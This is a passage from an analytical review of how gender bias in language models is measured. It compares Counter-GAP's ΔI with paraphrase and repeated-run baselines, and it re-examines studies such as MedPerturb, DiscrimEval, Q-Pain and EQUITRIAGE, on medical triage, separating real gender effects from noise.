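Xie and colleagues observe that the accuracy gap tends to be easier to remove than ΔI. In three of the eight treated models, the gap was no longer significant but ΔI still was, so someone who measured only the gap would have considered them fixed. These were BERT-base with either method and SpanBERT-large with anonymised names.

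The opposite also happened, though the paper doesn't discuss it. With anonymised names, the gap grew from 0.50 to 2.99 points in BERT-large and from 2.30 to 5.14 points in SpanBERT-base. ΔI fell in BERT-large and didn't change in SpanBERT-base, so someone who measured only ΔI would have missed that both models had become clearly worse for women. ΔI includes the average effect only as its square, and 5.14 points squared is 0.26%, about a tenth of SpanBERT-base's ΔI.

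Xie and colleagues write that both methods effectively reduce ΔI. For the anonymised method, this is true of BERT-base and perhaps BERT-large, but SpanBERT-large's ΔI fell by only half a quadruple. The name-swapping results also need some caution, because BERT-large's remaining ΔI of 1.30% isn't significant while the anonymised SpanBERT-large's 1.45% is, and the two differ by only one and a half quadruples. With name-swapping, only SpanBERT-large's ΔI came close to zero, at 0.15%.

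Name swapping succeeds partly because the training resembles the test. Counter-GAP also swaps masculine and feminine names, and the training method takes its names from the same list that determined the gender of names in the test. Training on placeholders did worse, perhaps because the model never learns that the gender of a name shouldn't matter.

Neither method harmed the models' general ability much. Overall accuracy on Counter-GAP rose in seven of the eight treated models and fell by 0.72 points in SpanBERT-base with anonymised names. On OntoNotes, name swapping lowered the F1 score of every model, but by at most 0.79 points.

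Xie and colleagues report one result for each combination of model and method. Their significance test covers the choice of passages but not random variation between training runs, which can matter. *Rewriting History* got different results when it repeated part of a language model's training on exactly the same data, so it averaged three runs for its experiment on gender. The jump to 5.14 points and some of the improvements might look different after a few more runs.

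That experiment also limited bias cancellation while using an accuracy gap. It selected WinoBias pairs that the model got right only when the pronoun fitted the stereotype, and it treated male and female stereotypes separately. Initially, the errors on the selected pairs all went in the same direction, so they could not cancel each other out.

### Later uses

No later study that applies Counter-GAP or ΔI has turned up. Some studies of newer language models make similar comparisons, though.

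The closest study is *Bias in the Tails* by Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026). They had four language models summarise résumés that were identical except for the applicant's name, using one name for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders. The last sentence of each summary assessed how well the applicant fitted a job. They ran every prompt twice and compared the variation between names with the variation between two runs for the same name. Unlike I_within, this baseline doesn't include swaps between names of the same group.

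GPT-4o-mini's results resemble BERT-large's. When it scored applicants using only the last sentence of summaries written by the model Gemma, the average scores of the eight groups didn't differ significantly. But in 14.0% of cases, the highest and lowest scores for the same résumé under eight names differed by at least 2 points on a ten-point scale. When GPT-4o-mini scored the résumés directly, this happened in only 5.4% of cases, but the group averages differed significantly. Using the summaries replaced a bias in a consistent direction with larger differences that cancelled out in the averages.

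Not all of these differences are reactions to group membership. Nghiem and colleagues also measured the tone of the last sentence. Where changing the name altered the tone a lot, running the prompt again with the same name also altered it a lot in 72% to 88% of cases, depending on the model and the measure of tone.

*EQUITRIAGE* reports a measure closer to I_within. When it replaced a patient's name with another of the same race and gender, Gemini 3 Flash changed its urgency rating 18.5% of the time. This is a flip rate, so it isn't directly comparable with BERT-base's I_within of 16%, but it suggests that newer models can still be sensitive to names.

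Even a baseline of same-gender names may not isolate gender, because masculine and feminine names also tend to be spelled differently. In *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, Kong (2026) studied how first names affect the scores of ColBERTv2, a search model that rates how well a document matches a query. For one part of the score, Kong tried to predict each name's effect from the effects of 59 other names. The gender associated with a name explained 14.3% of the variation, and short letter sequences explained 12.8%. Gender and spelling overlap too much to tell from these figures which one the model responds to. ΔI has the same problem, since replacing Oswald with Alice changes both the gender and the spelling.

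## How many changed answers have nothing to do with gender?

Exchanging names within a gender shows how much names affect a model's predictions. Any other change of wording may also affect them, and Yang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They used 919 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions that describe a patient and offer four answers, and left out questions in which gender matters medically. In one copy of each question they swapped the patient's gender, and in another they kept the gender and had a language model reword one randomly chosen sentence. They gave all the versions to two models derived from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

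| Model size | Answers changed by gender swap | Answers changed by paraphrase | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.8 points | 0.272 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 1.4 points | 0.038 |

Swapping gender changed about 137 of the smaller model's answers, and paraphrasing changed about 130. The difference of seven answers is well within chance, but without the paraphrases for comparison, the model would seem to depend heavily on gender. The larger model changed fewer answers after either edit, and its difference of about 13 answers is probably real, though small. The paper's abstract gives only the smaller model's figures.

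### Why a swap changes more than gender

Yang and colleagues explain the problem with an idea from causal inference. To speak of "the effect" of a treatment, researchers have to assume that every version of the treatment has the same effect, which statisticians call treatment variation irrelevance. Gender has many versions in a text, such as "male", "he" or a first name, and a model may react differently to each. A swap therefore changes both the patient's gender and the words that express it. The new words may be rarer or fit the sentence differently, and either could change an answer even if gender itself had no influence.

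The causal literature offers several ways to handle an edit that can be made in different versions. Researchers can specify the edit narrowly enough that its versions no longer differ, or try many versions and check that the effect is stable. Yang and colleagues instead estimate an average effect over versions and check whether it exceeds the average effect of edits that preserve the meaning.

Comparing gender swaps with paraphrases doesn't fully separate the effect of gender from the effect of wording, because a paraphrase changes different words than a gender swap does. Replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" shows how much a one-word edit typically matters, but not how much replacing "he" with "she" would matter if the model ignored gender.

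### Matching the length of the edit

The main baseline perturbation is a paraphrase that changes the same share of the text's tokens as the gender swap did. A program counts the tokens that the swap changed, and GPT-5.2 then paraphrases the original text. If the paraphrase's share of changed tokens differs from the swap's by more than half a percentage point, GPT-5.2 tries again, up to 50 times. If every attempt fails, Yang and colleagues keep the closest one that doesn't exceed the swap's share. In one text, a patient describes a "somewhat intense ache" after sneezing. The gender swap changes one of the 58 tokens, so the paraphrase also changes one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly".

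The simpler baseline adds the same sentence to every text, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment." Yang and colleagues treat the sentence as irrelevant, but it could matter a little when the question is whether a patient can cope at home.

They then test whether the swap has a larger effect than the baseline. For the flip rate, they use the bootstrap test described earlier, drawing each text together with both of its edited versions. For measures that give each text its own score, such as how far the answer probabilities moved, they use a paired t-test on the differences between the two edits.

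A gender swap has to be compared with a paraphrase of the same length, because longer edits change more answers. Yang and colleagues paraphrased 100 patient texts at five levels, changing from 5% to 60% of the tokens, and gave them to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The flip rate rose with the share of tokens changed, from 6% to 14% on whether the patient could manage at home and from 5% to 13% on whether the patient should see a doctor. It stayed flat on a third question, to which the model almost always answered yes. A gender swap usually changes only a few tokens, so comparing it with a paraphrase that rewrote a fifth of the text could hide a real effect of gender.

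### The re-analysis of MedPerturb

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, reported that changes in gender and writing style affect language models' treatment advice more than doctors'. They made the gender-swapped texts by telling a small language model to change only the gender. They excluded conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer.

Yang and colleagues repeated the model part of this study with paraphrases added. They used 100 texts, some of them summaries of cancer patients that GPT-4 wrote and the rest health questions from Reddit. Two sizes of Llama 3.1 answered three yes-or-no questions about each text: whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic or emergency department, and needed resources such as lab tests. The edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the patient sound uncertain ("maybe", "I think"), or made the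 language more colourful ("really", exclamation marks).

The table shows the flip rate after each edit minus the flip rate after the matching paraphrase, in percentage points. There are 100 texts, so each point corresponds to one text.

| Edit | Home, 8B | Visit, 8B | Resources, 8B | Home, 70B | Visit, 70B | Resources, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
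| Gender removed | −2 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Uncertain | 0 | +2 | −1 | 0 | −10 | −3 |
| Colourful | +17 | +6 | 0 | +2 | 0 | +1 |

Five measures for each combination of edit, question and model gave 120 tests. Only five were significant after a correction for the number of tests, all for colourful language on the smaller model. None of the 60 tests involving gender was significant. Removing the gender never changed more answers than a paraphrase did, and usually changed fewer.

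The paraphrases matched the gender edits well in length, with 196 of 200 within the tolerance. They matched the style edits poorly, because those often rewrote more than half of the text. Every paraphrase outside the tolerance was too short, which makes an effect more likely to appear. Some of the 17-point excess for colourful language may therefore come from the length of those edits, but the gender result doesn't have this problem.

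Yang and colleagues also tried a weaker control, which compares each edit with the variation in the model's answers to an unchanged prompt. They drew ten answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.7, a moderately random setting. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit's effect exceeded this sampling noise, but in 12 of those 14 it was not significantly larger than the paraphrase's. Two of the 12 were gender swaps on the larger model, which changed its answers more than sampling noise did but not detectably more than the paraphrase did.

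The paraphrase baseline may not be the only reason those 12 disappeared. The sampling test uses ten sampled answers per prompt, while the paraphrase test uses answer probabilities or a majority vote over three answers. The paraphrase test is also stricter, because the edit has to shift the answers more than the paraphrase does on average. Yang and colleagues say they can't tell how much each difference contributes.

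### Controls with a known answer

A test that almost never detects an effect might be too strict. To check this, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked the models "Is this patient male?" The swap changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's, far more than the paraphrases did, and the effect was significant on every measure. As a negative control, they kept the same question but made the patient one year older. On the smaller model, the effect of this change was not significant on four of the five measures and barely significant on the fifth (p = 0.046).

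The positive control changes nearly every answer, so it doesn't show whether the procedure would detect gender bias in a few answers out of a hundred. The same procedure did detect a small effect of gender on predicted occupations when applied to several thousand biographies instead of 100 patients.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used a more informative control. They tested five language models on job applications, credit files and emergency cases that differed only in the person's name, then planted disparities of known size in the emergency rankings to check whether their analysis would detect them. It recovered 0.48 of a planted 0.50 disparity and 0.08 of a planted 0.10, but they couldn't distinguish the smaller result from zero. The study could therefore have missed disparities of 0.10 or less in those rankings. None of its 36 planned comparisons between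 demographic groups was significant after correction.

Their study also measured the effect of an irrelevant factor, the order in which candidates were listed. The models ranked a candidate 0.11 places higher for being listed first. In standardised units, this is about twice the largest demographic effect in the rankings, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

### DiscrimEval and Q-Pain

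Yang and colleagues applied the paraphrase baseline to two older tests that had found discrimination. DiscrimEval, which Tamkin and colleagues published in 2023, describes a person and requires a yes-or-no decision. Yang and colleagues used 70 of its scenarios and compared a 60-year-old white man with 14 profiles that each differed from him in gender, race or age.

None of the 14 changes had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase of the same length on either Llama model, even though the raw effects were substantial. Describing the person as a woman raised the log-odds of a yes by 0.21 on the smaller model and by 0.33 on the larger one, where the odds were therefore about 39% higher. Describing the person as Black raised the log-odds on the larger model by 1.00, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. These results don't contradict the original study, because it tested a different model,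 Claude 2.0.

It also doesn't show that the Llama models treat the groups equally, because the tests ignore the direction of each change. Suppose that describing someone as a woman raises the log-odds by 0.3 in every scenario, while paraphrases raise them by 0.3 in half of the scenarios and lower them by 0.3 in the others. Both edits move the answers equally far, so the tests would find no difference between them, even though the model would consistently favour women. Yang and colleagues describe the tests as non-directional, and the tests don't cover the average effects that they report.

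The other re-analysis does compare averages. Q-Pain, which Logé and colleagues published in 2021, describes 50 patients in pain and varies their race and gender. Yang and colleagues repeated the original experiment with GPT-2 Large, an old, small model. Of 28 comparisons between groups, five showed a significant difference in the probability of refusing treatment. One of the five, between Asian women and Asian men, varied only gender. In four of the five, including that one, a matched paraphrase also shifted the probability significantly.

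Rewording can shift even an average in one direction, which random noise wouldn't do. But the effects of rewording and of changing race or gender can both be significant and still differ in size. To show that race or gender adds nothing beyond rewording, the analysis would have to test the difference between the two effects.

### What the null results leave open

Yang and colleagues describe their null results as a failure to distinguish gender from paraphrasing, not as proof that gender has no effect. Their medical samples are small. With 100 texts and a flip rate of about 10% after either edit, the gender swap would have to change roughly 11 more answers than the paraphrase to pass the corrected significance threshold, or somewhat fewer if both edits tend to change the same answers. For MedQA, the smaller model's p-value implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the data are compatible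 with a flip rate up to about 3 points higher after the gender swap than after the paraphrase.

Gender adds only the square of its effect to the flip rate, as it does to ΔI, so dividing the baseline flip rate by the gender-swap flip rate is too simple a way to estimate the share of changed answers that had nothing to do with gender. That calculation gives 95% for the smaller model (14.1 divided by 14.9) and 81% for the larger one. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, show the squared relationship for yes-or-no answers, where the rest of the expected flip rate is the rate at which two runs of the same prompt disagree, averaged over both genders. MedQA has four options and its baseline is a paraphrase, so the result applies only loosely. If it applied exactly, the excesses of 0.8 and 1.4 points over the baseline would correspond to gender effects of about 9 and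 12 points.

A flip rate can fall below the noise even when gender has a large effect. Suppose a model admits a man to hospital in 60% of runs and an otherwise identical woman in 90%. Two runs for the man disagree 48% of the time, but a run for each gender disagree only 42% of the time. An audit that measured the noise for men alone would conclude that the swap had less effect than chance. Two runs for the woman disagree 18% of the time, so the average noise is 33%. The flip rate exceeds this by 9 points, which is the square of the 30-point effect (0.3² = 0.09). ΔI avoids the error because I_within averages the noise over both genders.

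Yang and colleagues concede that any rewording of a patient's description might change its meaning, since even a small change can shift the emphasis or make the patient sound less reliable. A paraphrase that changes the meaning raises the baseline and makes a real effect of gender harder to detect.

The size of the baseline also depends on how the texts are reworded. *Lost in Translation* (2026) measures how much a bias score changes when only the wording changes. On the same 92 items, rewriting by a language model changed the score by 0.005, while machine translation into another language and back changed it by 0.019 to 0.030. Some of that gap is due to chance, because the largest figure, 0.030 for German, falls to 0.002 on the full set. Still, a researcher could make the same gender effect look large or negligible by choosing a different rewording method.

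### Dividing by the noise or subtracting it

FairPair, the ratio by Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, includes a baseline. Its formula divides the squared dissimilarity between continuations for John and for Jane by the product of the variation within each set. Changing John to Jane before scoring also guards against bias in the scoring software. For example, a standard classifier rated one sentence 14% more likely to be toxic when Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues changed "white" to "black".

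The table shows the results for sentiment. All values except the ratio are multiplied by 100. The last column, which isn't in the paper, subtracts the average variation within the sets from B, as ΔI does with inconsistencies.

| Model | Variation within John's set | Variation within Jane's set | B | FairPair ratio | B minus average variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 22.9 | 24.3 | 23.9 | 1.03 | 0.30 |
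| GPT-J | 20.4 | 21.3 | 20.8 | 1.00 | −0.05 |
| LLaMA-13B | 19.0 | 19.4 | 19.3 | 1.01 | 0.10 |
| InstructGPT | 16.3 | 20.8 | 19.2 | 1.09 | 0.65 |

Even for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, about 97% of the dissimilarity between the continuations for John and those for Jane also occurs between continuations of the same prompt. The rest may still matter, because continuations for John more often mentioned professional skills, finance and technology, while those for Jane more often mentioned family, hobbies and a caring personality.

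InstructGPT differs most whether we divide by the noise or subtract it, but the two methods rank SpanBERT-large and BERT-large in opposite orders. A ratio has no unit, so researchers can use it to compare results for sentiment with results for word choice. But unlike a difference, a ratio grows without limit as the noise approaches zero, and it is undefined for a model that always gives the same output.

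Subtraction is better than a ratio for measuring how many decisions gender affects, because the result is still a share of the decisions. A ratio of 1.25 could describe a model that changes 5% of its answers or one that changes 50%.

### What each control removes

The controls differ in what they allow to change besides gender.

| Control | What changes in the comparison | What it removes | What can still pass for gender bias |
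|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Nothing | Random variation in the output | Reactions to particular names and to any rewording |
| Names exchanged within a gender | Only the names | Reactions to particular names | Reactions to the other words that a swap changes |
| Matched paraphrase | As many tokens as the swap changed | General sensitivity to rewording | Reactions to particular names, if the paraphrase keeps them |

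The simplest control is to run the same text repeatedly, and this alone changes many answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues had a language model make six yes-or-no decisions about each of 16 invented patients, and ran each unchanged case ten times. Two runs of the same case disagreed on a decision 8.7% of the time on average. The figure was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. A noise level measured on one model or decision could therefore be badly wrong for another.

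Some researchers try to remove the randomness instead. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds a phrase about the patient to each case and uses deterministic decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. The paper argues that any difference then comes from the added phrase and not from sampling noise. That is reasonable for a model on the researcher's own computer, but the answer could still change because text was added, not because of what the phrase means. Bellibatlu and colleagues also found that a model run by an outside provider gave inconsistent answers 2.3% of the time even at a temperature of zero.

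The random seed, the number that determines the random choices during generation, must also either change in both the repeated runs and the swap or stay fixed in both. In one experiment in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), Gemma 3 12B changed its decision about strong opioids in 17.9% of pairs when only the seed changed and in 5.7% when only the patient's stated race or sex changed. Comparing these two figures makes the model look remarkably fair, but the seed changed in only the first case. When both the seed and the patient's identity changed, the figure was 19.3%. Across all the models and settings in the larger study, changing both typically raised the share of changed answers by only half a percentage point over changing the seed alone.

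Nghiem and colleagues used the same seed to summarize résumés that differed only in the name, but different seeds to summarize the same résumé twice under one name. A shared seed can make two outputs more alike, so this design makes an effect of names harder to detect. They still found slightly less word overlap between summaries for different names than between summaries for the same name, which is stronger evidence of an effect than the same difference would be without the shared seed.

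Repeated runs can't show whether a model reacts unusually to a particular name. In the experiments of Young and Matthews, Gemma 3 12B rated pain on a ten-point scale, and its ratings for the other groups were 0.13 points higher than for a white man named Greg Baker. Compared with another white man, Todd Walsh, the difference was 0.01. If the study had used only Greg Baker, a reaction to one name could have looked like a difference between groups. Vohra and Ravikiran guard against this with a placebo condition, which assigns names of the same race and gender to made-up groups. Any difference between these groups must come from the names or from chance, so the condition serves the same purpose as I_within.

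A matched paraphrase tests the effect of changing ordinary words, which repeated runs and exchanged names do not. This matters for Counter-GAP because its gender swap changes more words than its comparison within genders, and the extra changes could produce more inconsistency even in a model that ignores gender. In the experiment on edit length, the flip rate rose by about 0.15 points for each additional percentage point of changed tokens. If pronouns and other gendered words make up 5% of a passage, changing them would add about 0.7 points to I_across, or roughly half of SpanBERT-large's ΔI. This estimate is rough because it comes from a different model and task, and it is far too small to explain BERT-base's ΔI of 4.79%. Adding a paraphrase of each of the four texts in a quadruple, with the names exchanged and as many other words changed as in the gender swap, would show how much of ΔI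 comes from the length of the edit.

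## How often do current language models change a medical judgement when the patient's gender changes?

Triage nurses in emergency departments decide which patients need treatment first. Many US hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1 (needs resuscitation) to level 5 (not urgent). *EQUITRIAGE* gave this task to five language models and found that swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of their answers. Much of this is probably noise, which in one model hides a clear disadvantage for women.

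The patient descriptions come from the records of a Boston hospital. Each gives the patient's name, age and gender, followed by the main complaint, vital signs, pain level and medication. The swap changes only the name and gender, so a 59-year-old woman called Keisha becomes a 59-year-old man called DeShawn with the same abdominal pain and pulse. There are 9,346 such pairs. All the models ran at temperature zero, which should make their answers repeatable.

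The sample includes many severe cases by design. Nurses assigned level 1 to 16.8% of these patients, compared with 5.9% of the hospital's emergency patients overall, so the results don't translate directly into errors per hospital. The models chose the same level as the nurse for only 35% to 44% of the descriptions.

### Flip rates and net effects

Besides the flip rate, the study reports a direction ratio. This is the number of pairs in which the model rated the woman less urgent, divided by the number in which it rated the man less urgent. It also reports the demographic parity difference, which here is the absolute difference between the shares of women and men rated level 1 or 2.

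The flip rate F and the direction ratio R together give a net effect, which the paper doesn't report:

net effect = F × (R − 1) / (R + 1)

This is the share of pairs in which the woman was rated less urgent, minus the share in which the man was.

| Model | Flip rate | Direction ratio | Woman less urgent | Man less urgent | Net effect | Parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 8.2% | 3.8% | +4.4 points | 0.024 |
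| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 6.7% | 5.0% | +1.7 points | 0.021 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 5.2% | 4.7% | +0.5 points | 0.004 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 6.1% | 6.6% | −0.5 points | 0.002 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 21.0% | 22.8% | −1.8 points | 0.007 |

Nemotron changed its answer on about 4,090 pairs. It rated the woman less urgent in about 1,960 of them and the man less urgent in about 2,130, a net difference of 170. DeepSeek changed its answer on only about 1,120 pairs, but its net difference was 410. DeepSeek's net effect is more than twice as large as Nemotron's, although its flip rate is about a quarter as high.

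The 95% intervals for the direction ratio exclude 1 for DeepSeek (1.90 to 2.44), Gemini (1.19 to 1.52) and Nemotron (0.87 to 0.98). The other two models show no clear preference overall.

All five parity differences are below 0.05, the acceptable limit that the researchers had set in advance. However, opposite changes cancel out in this measure, and it isn't affected by changes that don't cross the line between levels 2 and 3. For example, a model could move many women from level 3 to level 4 without changing the result.

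The paper also compares its direction ratios with a study of more than 150,000 French emergency admissions, in which a model gave patients a less urgent rating about 2.1% more often when they were presented as women. The paper describes its own effects as substantially larger, but a ratio of 2.15 can't be compared directly with a difference of 2.1%. Its net effects of 1.7 and 4.4 points suggest that the two studies found effects of a similar size.

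### Identical texts also got different answers

Another of the study's conditions, called "blind", was meant to test whether hiding the patient's identity reduces bias. It deletes the line with the name, age and gender, and replaces any remaining "he" or "she" with "they". But the two texts in a pair differed only in the name, gender and pronouns, so they should be identical after blinding, and any difference between the model's answers must be noise.

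This conclusion is this report's inference from the appendix of *EQUITRIAGE*, which describes the deletion and prints an original text, its gender-swapped copy and the blinded version. The paper itself doesn't draw the conclusion.

| Model | Flip rate, name and gender swapped | Flip rate, blinded texts | Direction ratio, blinded texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.22 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0.99 |
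| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 1.00 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.93 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.99 |

The direction ratios support the inference, because noise should favour neither gender and all five intervals include 1. Even Gemini's ratio of 1.22 is unremarkable, since it is based on about 50 changed answers and its interval runs from 0.71 to 2.20.

The paper instead treats the second-to-last column as the result of a remedy. It reports that blinding nearly eliminated Gemini's sensitivity to gender, left DeepSeek's flip rate unchanged and increased Nemotron's. Neither text mentions gender after blinding, so Nemotron's increase must have another cause.

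The researchers had decided in advance to attribute flip rates below 5% to random variation, and they concluded that all five models showed systematic sensitivity to gender. But three of the five apparently exceed 5% on identical texts, so a flip rate above 5% isn't enough to show that those models respond to gender. The researchers checked random variation directly only in Gemini, the most stable model in the table. They repeated 500 descriptions, and 2 of the 499 usable answers changed. Bellibatlu and colleagues list *EQUITRIAGE* among the audits that don't measure noise on the same cases and in the same run, though its blind condition seems to have done so unintentionally.

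Noise is possible at temperature zero because the temperature affects only how the output is chosen from the computed probabilities, and those probabilities can vary. A server processes several requests together, and the composition of each batch can change the order in which numbers are added, and therefore the rounding. If two urgency levels are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen. But 63.5% is too high to attribute confidently to rounding. The service may, for example, have ignored the temperature setting for Nemotron.

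The blinded figures only approximate the noise in the main test, because the models saw less information. Nemotron's agreement with the nurses fell by half without the patient line, which suggests that the blinded cases were harder for it. On average, swapping the gender should change at least as many judgements as rerunning each of the two texts unchanged, so the noise in Nemotron's main test was probably no more than its flip rate of about 44%. We can't tell how much of that 44% was noise, so the flip rate alone is no evidence that Nemotron reacts to gender.

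DeepSeek's flip rate is also close to the noise, but the model rated women as less urgent twice as often as men, an imbalance that noise wouldn't produce. An average shift of 4.4 points adds very little to a flip rate, because each effect contributes only through its square. Subtracting the noise from DeepSeek's flip rate would therefore not be enough alone to detect the clearest gender bias in the study.

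### Was it the name or the gender?

The researchers also tested DeepSeek and Gemini on the versions that change only the gender or only the name. Comparing results between these versions is a modern counterpart to comparing I_across with I_within, although it uses flip rates.

| What changed | Flip rate, DeepSeek-V3.1 | Flip rate, Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Name and gender | 12.0% | 11.7% (different service) |
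| Gender only | 11.0% | 19.2% |
| Name only, within a gender | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Nothing | Not tested | 0.4% |

For DeepSeek, replacing a name with another of the same gender changed nearly as many answers as changing the patient's gender. The difference of 2.1 points, or about 200 pairs, is too large to be chance. The 9.9% also includes noise, so the noise on the full descriptions was probably somewhat lower than the 11.9% on the blinded ones.

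If the 2.1 points behave like ΔI, their square root suggests a typical gender effect of about 14 points per patient, compared with an average effect of 4.4 points. Gender would then matter a lot for some patients and little for others, or disadvantage women in some cases and men in others.

Changing only the gender word in the text given to DeepSeek produced a direction ratio of 1.57 and a net effect of 2.4 points against women. Also changing the name to match the gender word raised the net effect to 4.4 points. The larger effect is plausible because "Keisha, 59-year-old male" gives conflicting cues about gender, which a matching name such as "DeShawn" removes.

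Surprisingly, changing both the name and the gender flipped fewer of Gemini's answers than changing either alone. The researchers suggest that a name that fits the gender stabilises the model's predictions. A simpler explanation is that they ran the main test through one online service and the additional versions through another. They collected 9,346 answers for each of the three additional versions, so they don't seem to have run the originals again on the second service. In that case, the 19.2% and the 18.5% both include differences between the two services. The repeated runs wouldn't reveal these differences, because both used the second service.

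Gemini's 11.7% therefore isn't comparable with its other figures, and its 18.5% doesn't measure sensitivity to names alone. The gender-only and name-only versions share the same problem, so comparing them with each other is fairer, and their results differ by only 0.7 points. The blinded texts ran on the first service, where Gemini's noise was about 0.5%. Most of the 11.7% is therefore a real reaction to the new name or gender, but the data don't show which.

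A third additional version removes the name and gender but keeps the age. DeepSeek's direction ratio was 1.25 in this version and 1.00 in the blind condition, which also removes age. The paper concludes that age accounts for part of the bias, but this doesn't follow, because the two ratios come from different kinds of comparison. The 1.25 comes from comparing each original, which states the gender, with an edited copy, while the 1.00 comes from comparing two identical texts, which would give about 1.00 whatever the role of age.

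### Chest pain and older women

DeepSeek's bias was strongest for chest pain, where it rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10, a ratio of 9.1. Gemini's ratio was also highest for chest pain, at 4.83. This is worrying because women with heart problems already wait longer than men for assessment. The researchers had expected an equally strong effect for psychiatric complaints, but the ratios there were only 1.45 for DeepSeek and 1.20 for Gemini.

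The overall figures also hide differences by age.

| Age of patient | Direction ratio, Gemini-3-Flash | Net effect | Direction ratio, GPT-4.1-Nano | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 44 | 0.91 | −0.6 points | 0.80 | −1.1 points |
| 45 to 64 | 1.66 | +2.6 points | 1.16 | +0.8 points |
| 65 and over | 2.13 | +3.9 points | 1.68 | +2.4 points |

GPT-4.1-Nano appears almost unbiased when all ages are combined because it tended to rate younger men and older women as less urgent. Here too the opposite biases cancel, this time in a signed average, which would otherwise be the natural way to look for bias. DeepSeek disadvantaged women in every age group, most of all between 45 and 64, where its ratio was 2.90.

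*EQUITRIAGE* notes that the reverse pattern appears in human medicine, where young women have fared worst compared with men of the same age after a heart attack. The comparison is loose because it sets deaths in hospital against the models' urgency ratings for all kinds of complaints. But an audit that tested only young women, because the human gap is largest there, would have missed the effect in Gemini.

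### Why the admission rates looked fair

The researchers also checked whether the urgency levels mean the same thing for women and men. If a model is well calibrated, women and men with the same rating should be equally likely to need hospital care. For each level, the researchers compared the shares of women and men who were admitted or transferred, or who died. The calibration gap is the largest difference between the two shares at any level.

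DeepSeek and Gemini, the two models that most clearly disadvantaged women, looked the fairest on this measure because they had the smallest gap, at 1.3 percentage points. The gap was 2.0 points for Nemotron, 2.5 for GPT-4.1-Nano and 2.6 for Mistral, all within the limit of 3 points.

The check was unlikely to detect a bias of this size. About 58% of the patients DeepSeek placed at level 2 later needed hospital care, compared with 43% at level 3. If 5% of the women at level 3 would have been placed at level 2 had they been men, the admission rate for women at level 3 would rise by 5% of the 15-point difference, or less than one point.

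The calculation also appears to include the swapped copies. If so, every patient counts once as a woman and once as a man, with the same outcome both times. DeepSeek gave 88% of the pairs the same level, and those pairs would add the same numbers to the totals for women and men, which almost guarantees near-equal admission rates.

### Step-by-step reasoning and fairness instructions

Two other prompts tested whether instructions can reduce the bias. One tells the model to reason through the complaint, the vital signs and the resources needed before giving a level. The other tells it to use only clinical signs of severity and to ignore age, gender, race and name.

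| Model | Flip rate, standard | Flip rate, step by step | Flip rate, fairness | Net effect, standard | Net effect, step by step | Net effect, fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 57.5% | 11.3% | +4.4 | +8.6 | +4.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 11.6% | 11.7% | +1.7 | 0.0 | +0.6 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 46.9% | 38.1% | +0.5 | −3.5 | −4.2 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 46.9% | 34.3% | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.8 |
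| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.9% | 48.9% | −1.8 | −3.4 | −1.0 |

Step-by-step reasoning made every model agree less with the nurses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, Gemini's score fell from 0.598 to 0.006 and Nemotron's from 0.436 to −0.017. Gemini placed 93% of all patients at level 1, so its net effect of zero does not indicate fairness.

The paper's explanation is that models treat each risk factor they list as a reason for greater urgency. A technical fault is also possible. The prompt asks for four numbered steps before the answer, and the researchers limited responses to 1,024 tokens, so their software may sometimes have read a step number as the urgency level. The published results don't settle this.

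*EQUITRIAGE* concludes that reasoning increases sensitivity to gender, but it didn't run any description more than once with the reasoning prompt. Small random differences have more chance to grow in a longer response, so random variation could account for much of the increase.

The direction ratio is misleading here as well. With step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek's net effect against women almost doubled, and its parity difference rose from 0.024 to 0.075, the only value in the study above the 0.05 limit. Its direction ratio nevertheless fell from 2.15 to 1.35. Random changes go in both directions about equally, so adding more of them pulls the ratio towards 1 even if the bias remains.

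The fairness instruction reduced Gemini's net effect by about two thirds without lowering its agreement with the nurses, but barely changed DeepSeek's net effect. It roughly tripled or quadrupled the flip rates of Mistral and GPT-4.1-Nano. The paper suggests that mentioning gender drew the models' attention to it. More noise could also explain the higher flip rates, but not GPT-4.1-Nano's shift from near balance to a net effect of 4.2 points against men.

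### Newer models and pain treatment

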